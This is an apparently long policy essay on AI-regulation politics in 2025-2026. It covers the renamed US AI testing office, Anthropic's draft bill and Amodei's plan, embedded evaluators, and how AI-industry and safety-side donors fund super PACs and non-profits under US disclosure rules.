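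Staff at the US AI Safety Institute had ties to both AI companies and donors who fund AI safety work. Paul Christiano, who led its safety work, had worked at OpenAI and then founded a research non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, came from Biden's White House and later joined Anthropic. These ties are weak evidence of influence because the field is so small that most people who know how to test an advanced model have worked for a developer or taken money from a safety donor. Nobody has pointed to a test that the institute added, dropped or softened to please a funder.

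The companies' lobbying is better documented. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic joined more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits in asking Congress to make the institute permanent. A voluntary testing office suits a large developer because it offers official reassurance without the risk of a veto. But Congress did not act, so the request failed the first part of the three-part test even though both companies supported it.

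In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An office that tests companies and defends them abroad has a conflict of interest, whoever proposed the arrangement. The change suited the industry and came after technology companies had donated to President Trump's inauguration, but Trump's own preference for lighter regulation explains it at least as well, and he had already revoked Biden's order. The office has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Trahan calls it the government's main AI testing office.

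Trump's 2026 executive order, which he had reportedly softened after hearing from Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, kept testing voluntary. Amodei wanted compulsory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Instead, the leading developers signed another voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

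Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force rather than a regulator, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. According to Hashim and Irwin, it also put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and former Uber executive, in charge of setting up incident reporting.

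At that meeting the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. David Sacks, a Trump fundraiser who opposes strict rules, co-chairs the council and so will help write the government's assessment of whether such rules are necessary. He has more influence over the design of oversight than any super PAC has been shown to have had. But asking the president's science council for a scientific report is ordinary, and Trump might have chosen Sacks for his opinions rather than his fundraising.

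### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have mostly used models much as customers do, shortly before release. They learn little this way about a model that a company uses internally, perhaps to write the code for its successor. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise an alarm.

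Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators could achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Apollo would gain work if the law required evaluators, but its warning is still sensible. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

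Donors who fund AI safety work also have an interest in this design. Open Philanthropy funded both GovAI and Apollo, and METR's critics say that its funders depend on Anthropic stock. A law requiring embedded evaluators could therefore put people with a financial link to Anthropic inside its competitors. This is a good reason to make evaluators disclose who funds them, though it isn't evidence that METR would misuse its access.

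### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest example of a company trying to design its own overseer comes from Anthropic, which is on the safety side of the AI debate. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared the draft with "a small number of congressional offices" because policymakers wanted to see its proposals as legal text.

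Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

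To block the model, Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator and would have to consider how a block might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

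Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. He also thought the draft would make models harder to block than under existing law, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending them over catastrophic risk. Cimino replied that the damage thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but he promised to revise the text on state powers.

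It is reasonable to fear that a president could use a quick blocking power against a company he dislikes, and Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a court could hear an appeal within days of a block, which would protect the company without leaving a dangerous model in use during the appeal. The draft instead gave most of the protection to the developer, so "regulatory capture" is a reasonably good description of it.

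Sacks attacked the same draft for covering too many companies. He said its threshold of 10^25 computing operations would eventually include most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A start-up that trains a model with 10^24 operations today and doubles the amount every year would cross that threshold in a little over three years. His complaint is compatible with Calvin's, because a law can cover many companies but rarely stop any of them, which is roughly what a large developer should want.

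### The competing proposals

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Evaluators the companies invite | Only the company |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | A court, if Commerce asks |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Auditors and embedded evaluators | The government |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, as Trahan described it in December 2026 | Independent evaluators embedded in the largest companies | The government, if a developer fails to reduce a catastrophic risk |

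Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would also make developers report near misses. States are building their own systems of private evaluators. Illinois requires yearly independent audits, and California will soon certify the evaluators who work with leading developers. Certification answers part of Bullock's objection, because an auditor that is too lenient with its clients could lose its certification. This works only if the state checks the auditors' work and is willing to decertify them.

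OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to humans. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next limit. Brockman is also one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network whose spending now conflicts with his stated policy. Its other main donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, have stressed the cost of regulation to start-ups, which is an argument for a high size threshold or for few duties on anyone. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would loosen regulation further by letting companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls this an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation.

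### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or release. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The plan is much stricter than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating weeks earlier.

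*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some critics wanted much more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement with China.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as he had called Anthropic's earlier lobbying. He argued that large developers can absorb its fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. Readers can test this argument by asking whom each provision would hurt.

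| Provision | Cost to Anthropic | Cost to its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and audits | Small relative to its revenue | Similar for large rivals, heavy for any start-ups covered |
| Embedded evaluators | Small, since it already works with some | Larger for companies that have none |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Large | Large for others that use AI to build AI, small for the rest |
| Government power to block | Large, especially while it leads | Large for anyone else near the lead |
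| Stricter state laws and full liability | Large | Large |

Sacks's argument is strongest on the first two provisions. A law requiring evaluators would make competitors do what Anthropic already does, and audits are a fixed cost of the kind he describes. But Amodei is writing about frontier AI, and a revenue threshold like California's $500 million would exempt most of the companies Sacks wants to protect. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress used only a low computing threshold.

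Sacks's argument does not work for the waiting period, because delay is not a fixed cost. A company with billions of dollars in sales riding on its next model loses far more from a 75-day wait than a start-up that adapts another company's model. It is less clear whether the wait would also protect Anthropic's position. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race. If Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival, it keeps that lead when both must wait 75 days after each new model. The rival catches up if the government instead holds every company at the same level of ability for six months. OpenAI's shared limits could work in this second way, so each company has proposed a design that may suit its own position.

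Anthropic says it has already delayed training its next model by six weeks. A company trying to hold back its competitors would want a law that makes them wait too, but so would one that sincerely wants to slow down and fears being overtaken. The provisions therefore don't reveal Anthropic's motive. But the November plan would seriously burden Anthropic, so I think Sacks's description fits the October draft better, though he objected to that draft for a different reason.

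Critics on the left object more fundamentally to AI companies designing their own regulation, regardless of who pays. Noah (2026), who supports regulation, raises this objection to Anthropic and OpenAI in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*. A company that writes the first draft can decide which dangers the new office looks for, and all three dangers in Anthropic's draft were catastrophic. An office built on that draft could fulfill its mandate without ever examining a hiring program that discriminates.

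### Calendars, comments and drafts

The evidence that donors shaped any of these federal bodies is thin, consisting mostly of people's former employers, meetings shortly before announcements, and designs that suited particular interests. Better records probably exist. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent the White House public comments on AI policy in March 2025, three months before Lutnick renamed the Safety Institute. Researchers could compare those comments with his instructions to the new centre. Officials' calendars would show which companies and funders met Lutnick's staff in those three months, and drafts of the instructions would show what changed after each meeting. The same records for September and October 2026 would help explain why the Super Intelligence Force has no power over companies and who suggested giving the risk report to Sacks's council.

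Congress offers the best opportunity to detect company influence, because Anthropic's draft is now public. Hashim thought the draft improved on the July version of the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Trahan's revision also addresses AI that improves itself. If the final bill uses Anthropic's wording on these subjects, the company very probably influenced the text. Different wording could be explained equally well by the summer's incidents, which gave every legislator a reason to worry about the same things.

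## What disclosure records show and hide on each side

Any test of influence requires knowing who gave money, how much and when. American law requires public disclosure of all three for some kinds of political money and none for others, and the two sides of the AI debate have relied on different kinds.

| Channel | What becomes public | How soon | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super PACs | Donors, transfers, payments and the candidates they back or oppose | Large advertising purchases within a day or two; donors monthly or quarterly in an election year | The people behind a non-profit donor |
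| 501(c)(4) groups | Total income and spending, and grants to other groups | In a yearly tax return, up to 10½ months after the year ends | Donors |
| Lobbying | Spending, lobbyists' names, subjects and bills | 20 days after each quarter | Which officials they met and what they asked for |
| Private foundations | Each grant, and the main contributors | In a yearly tax return, as above | Informal advice or conditions that came with a grant |
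| Donor-advised funds | Grants by the charity that runs the fund | In a yearly tax return, as above | Which donor chose which grant |
| Paid influencers | Sometimes a payment to the agency that hires them | With the payer's own report, if it files one | The influencer, the message and the fee |

### Named donors and promised money

Super PACs are the most open of these channels, but their disclosures can arrive late. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that the network had raised $100 million. The public could not check this until the end of January 2026, when Leading the Future filed its first report to the FEC. It had received $50.3 million and spent $11 million by 31 December. The launch figure probably included promises, since the total reaches $100.3 million only after adding Andreessen and Horowitz's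 February gifts and a further $25 million that the Brockmans promised but did not give.

The network's announced totals have remained well above those in its filings. The lead committee had reported only about $75 million of the more than $140 million that the network claimed in April 2026. The other $65 million or so could be money that affiliates raised separately, money in non-profits such as Build American AI, further pledges, or some of each. Koltai cites FEC filings for a total of $125 million but lists both Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders as donors, so that total may count the same $50 million twice.

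Donors can also time a gift so that voters learn of it too late. A super PAC that received money after mid-October did not have to report it until 3 December, a month after the election. *Money in Politics Roundup* (Petry, 2026) describes a committee that spent $6.5 million in the last weeks of a Kentucky primary before it had to name any donors. Leading the Future had little use for this tactic because its main donors had given by February.

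Voters can learn very little from the committees' names. By April, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven candidates in Texas, under names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Both belong to Public First, and the names of Leading the Future's committees, Think Big and American Mission, are no clearer. Even specialists can be imprecise about who gave the money. Petry describes Think Big as funded by OpenAI and Bores's defenders as funded by Anthropic, although the filings list the Brockmans, not OpenAI, as donors, and Anthropic says its gifts may not be used for elections.

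### The Delaware companies

A super PAC must disclose its spending as well as its donors. Think Big and American Mission report that nearly all their spending went to two new Delaware companies. By late October, Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. The payments covered advertising production, media placement, consulting and other services.

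Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC on 5 May 2026, when the sums were much smaller. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes the two companies as a way to conceal how the super PACs spend their money. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertisements. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both list mail centres as their official addresses. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that when a committee pays firms through a shell company, the law requires it to name the firms that do the work.

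Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal, but it did not answer The Intercept's questions. Lawyers for Donald Trump's campaign, which faced similar complaints, made the usual defence more fully, arguing that committees rarely have to list a contractor's "ultimate payees", according to Newsday. The evidence against the AI super PACs is suggestive but circumstantial, and the contractors' invoices would settle the matter.

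The FEC could demand those invoices, but it currently has too few commissioners to act on complaints. Even a full commission might deadlock, because no party may hold more than three of its six seats. ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit* reported during the 2024 campaign that disagreement among commissioners had blocked almost 30 investigations of Trump's campaign that the agency's lawyers had recommended.

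This arrangement hides the recipients of the money but not the donors. Campaign Legal Center suspects that some contractors want to hide their work against AI regulation from the public, or their work for one party from the other. Without the contractors' names, outsiders also cannot check whether the same firm works for a candidate and for the super PAC supporting her, which matters for the rule against coordination. The practice also occurs outside AI, and Campaign Legal Center made similar complaints about a super PAC active in Democratic primaries and about a Texas congressional candidate.

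### Public First Action's unnamed donors

On the safety side, the filings usually name an intermediary but not its donors. By early November, according to Koltai, the non-profit Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the super PAC Public First. The filings name only the non-profit as the source of that $24.3 million. Amodei and five colleagues gave Public First $3.15 million in their own names, about an eighth as much.

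The industry side's election spending is therefore much easier to trace. A researcher can date each of Horowitz's gifts and compare it with what Congress did next, but can't do this for most of Public First Action's donors. They may include AI researchers with no financial interest in the rules, or Anthropic investors with a large one.

The industry's non-profits, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, don't have to name their donors either. Of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by the end of June, up to $60 million came from donors who had not been publicly named. For Leading the Future's network, that figure is up to $65 million, or about $40 million if its April total included money the Brockmans had promised but not paid. The two sides may have raised similar sums from unnamed donors, but a much larger share of the safety side's election money comes from those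 donors.

A donor may not give money to a super PAC under a non-profit's name to hide their own. On 30 November the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) alleged such a scheme in a case unrelated to AI. CREW's *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC’s apparent straw donor scheme* describes an obscure, newly incorporated group as the apparent source of millions for a Senate race. Public First Action looks quite different because it has well-known leaders and its own programme. There is no public evidence that a donor told it to pass on a particular gift, but its filings alone could not rule that out.

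### Whether anyone can check Anthropic's condition

Axios reported that Public First Action held more than $50 million in April 2026, when the only disclosed gift to the group was Anthropic's first $20 million. At least $30 million must have come from other donors. That is more than the $24.3 million the group is known to have given its super PACs, so it could have kept all of Anthropic's money for education and policy work, as the company required.

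An outsider cannot confirm whose money the group spent on politics without seeing its internal accounts, which it does not have to publish. Its tax return for 2026, which could appear as late as November 2027, will show how much it spent but not where the money came from.

Even full compliance would not keep Anthropic's money from affecting elections. Suppose a non-profit has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $15 million on elections and $45 million on education. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The non-profit can spend the whole gift on education, cut its own education budget to $25 million and move the $20 million it has saved to elections. Education still gets $45 million, but election spending rises from $15 million to $35 million. Not one of the company's dollars has paid for a campaign. In general:

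largest possible rise in election spending = the smaller of the restricted gift and the other money planned for education

The gift can also raise the amount a 501(c)(4) group may legally spend on campaigning. If campaigning must stay below half of its spending, the non-profit could spend just under $30 million of its original $60 million on elections, and just under $40 million once it has $80 million. The $35 million in the example would have exceeded the limit without the company's gift.

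The condition would work as intended if Public First Action had planned no other education work, because it would then have no education money to shift to other uses. To check this, outsiders would need to know what the group would have done without Anthropic's gift, and no disclosure form requires that information. Anthropic can truthfully say that its money did not pay for advertisements about Bores, but not that the gift had no effect on the number of advertisements. A company that gave Build American AI money for "education" would be in the same position.

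### Lobbying reports, grants and donor-advised funds

Companies on both sides, such as Anthropic and Meta, file the same quarterly lobbying report, and they don't have to state what they asked legislators to change. Anthropic's published letters about SB 1047 are therefore far more informative than its lobbying reports. The law also doesn't require employees to register as lobbyists if they spend less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally calls the president will not appear on the list of lobbyists.

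In philanthropy, the safety side's funding is easier to trace. Private foundations must list every grant on their tax returns, and Coefficient Giving also voluntarily publishes a database of its grants. This openness partly explains how Weiss-Blatt could map the safety funders in such detail. A company that gives money directly to a university centre or think tank, rather than through a foundation, need not publish the gift, and the recipient need not name the company in its public tax return. These direct gifts are much harder to map, so a critic who counts only published grants will make the safety side look more dominant than it is.

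Donor-advised funds can hide donors on either side. A donor gives money to a charity that runs such funds, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends grants. The charity's tax return lists the grants but not which donor recommended each one. These funds cannot legally pay for election campaigns, but they can support research, fellowships and journalism. Nobody outside the charities can tell how much money for AI policy passes through them. An investor in Andreessen Horowitz's companies and an Anthropic employee could each support a think tank this way without the public knowing.

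### Paid influencers

Payments to social media influencers are probably the least visible of all. Petry explains that the FEC's rules for other campaign spending do not cover these payments, and that the Federal Trade Commission's disclosure rules apply to influencers who promote products, not politicians. More than a quarter of digital content creators said somebody had approached them about promoting political content during the 2024 election.

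Bleeding the Future, a campaign against the Leading the Future network, alleges that the network paid TikTok influencers to spread fear of an AI race with China, citing a Wired investigation. It also alleges that the network funded a news site whose reporters were AI programs. If these allegations from an opponent are true, audiences had no reliable way of knowing who had paid for what they saw. A safety group that paid influencers to warn about extinction could go undetected for the same reason, so a lack of known cases on that side is weak evidence that there are none.

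### Why the spending totals differ

Gage's total of $72.3 million comes from Transformer's tracker on 6 November and counts only what the tracked committees spent for or against candidates. The tracker uses only FEC data and follows a chosen set of committees, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. Stan's figure of $79 million comes from Molly White's Tech Influence Watch. It is consistent with White's rounded totals of $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone, which leave about $80 million for AI.

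Timing cannot explain the gap of nearly $7 million, because the smaller total is a day newer. Differences in which committees are counted may explain part of it. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes about $2 million that Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group backing Republicans, spent on four Senate races. Gage takes her figures for that group from White rather than Transformer, which suggests that Transformer's tracker may omit it. Totals for individual races also differ. AI money for Darline Graham in South Carolina comes to $3.2 million in Transformer's tracker, nearly $4.1 million in White's and $4.8 million in press reports.

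Double counting can easily produce a total near $110 million. Leading the Future transferred about $40 million to Think Big and American Mission, which then spent it on the campaigns. Adding those transfers to the $72.3 million gives about $112.3 million but counts the same $40 million twice. A total of $110 million therefore deserves caution unless its source shows that it includes something the other two totals omit, such as state races.

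Some totals are lower because they end at an earlier date. OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks political money, had counted $43.3 million on congressional races by the summer, according to KERA News (2026), and Sledge's $50.7 million covers only the two main networks' spending in the primaries. Campaign Legal Center's $180 million is larger because it counts what donors gave, including gifts to non-profits, rather than what committees spent on candidates.

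Of the $72.3 million, $27.9 million came from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety side, so by this count the safety side spent almost 60 per cent more on federal candidates. The federal totals leave out spending on state races, which could reverse that. Besides Meta's own $65 million, Meta and Google together set up a $10 million committee in California, according to a report cited by Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Leading the Future also gave $3 million to a state committee in Florida.

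The industry side's $27.9 million is also about $11 million less than what Think Big and American Mission paid their two Delaware companies. Some of the difference may be consulting and other costs that committees do not report as spending on a candidate. A list of the real contractors would help show where the money went.

### Who pays for the trackers

Coefficient Giving, the main funder of Transformer, is on one side of the fight that Transformer's tracker records. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses this funding and states that the publication keeps its editorial independence. Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center, the charity that places reporters in newsrooms. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund among the center's other funders.

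This is a reason to check the tracker rather than discard it. Its figures come from public filings, so anyone can verify them. Bias could more easily enter through its choice of committees and its labels, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", which describe each side more favorably than its opponents would. Transformer has also published a call for AI safety committees to be more open about their funders, which a publication serving those funders would have reason to avoid.

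White asks her readers for paid memberships, so she doesn't depend on the large AI donors. But she openly criticizes the cryptocurrency and AI industries' political spending, presumably with her readers' approval. Her tracker and Transformer's have similar totals despite being funded differently, which is some reassurance that both are accurate.

### Whether naming donors weakens an advertisement

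Experiments suggest that disclosing an outside group's donors can weaken its attacks on a candidate. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013), in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, showed people a group's attack and told some of them about its donors. Those who were told supported the candidate more than those who saw only the attack. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that attacks from an unknown group worked better than attacks from a candidate, but that disclosing the group's donors removed this advantage.

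The researchers in these experiments gave participants the information. Few voters look up FEC filings, so in a real campaign the effect depends on reporters or opponents telling them what the filings show. Neither experiment dealt with AI, and people might react differently to a venture capitalist, an AI company and a worried researcher.

In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped her, according to Bot Mutiny. But people are poor at predicting their own reactions, and Guardrails Alliance, which commissioned the poll, had an interest in the answer. If voters do feel this way, both sides have a reason to hide their donors.

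### Rules that would close the gaps

The DISCLOSE Act, which Petry recommends, would require groups that spend money on federal campaigns to name their major donors. The House has passed versions of it several times. It would affect Public First Action most. A further rule could require non-profits to pay for election work from a separate account with named donors. Outsiders could then check that Anthropic's money had not gone into that account, but not whether it had freed up other money for the account.

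On the industry side, the most useful change would be a rule that clearly requires super PACs to name the firms that do their work, however many companies the payment passes through. This rule would achieve little until the FEC has enough members to enforce it. Super PACs could also report large gifts within 48 hours in the last weeks of a campaign, as candidates already must. Reports from Meta's state committees are scattered among state agencies, and a common format would let researchers add them to the federal totals.

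California requires a disclaimer on paid political posts, and Congress could do the same nationally, but influencers in the state have already been accused of ignoring the rule. Lobbying reports would reveal much more if companies had to state which provision they wanted changed, and how.

The main objection to these rules is that donors to unpopular causes may face harassment. The Supreme Court took this seriously in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), which struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names. The objection is stronger for charities that pay for research than for groups that pay for election advertising, where eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure requirements. A high threshold would also protect small donors, since someone who gives $200 to a group worried about AI has little influence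 to disclose. It would still cover someone who gives $10 million, who may have a great deal.

Both sides could disclose more now, without waiting for Congress. Public First Action and Build American AI could name their large donors, and Think Big and American Mission could name their contractors.
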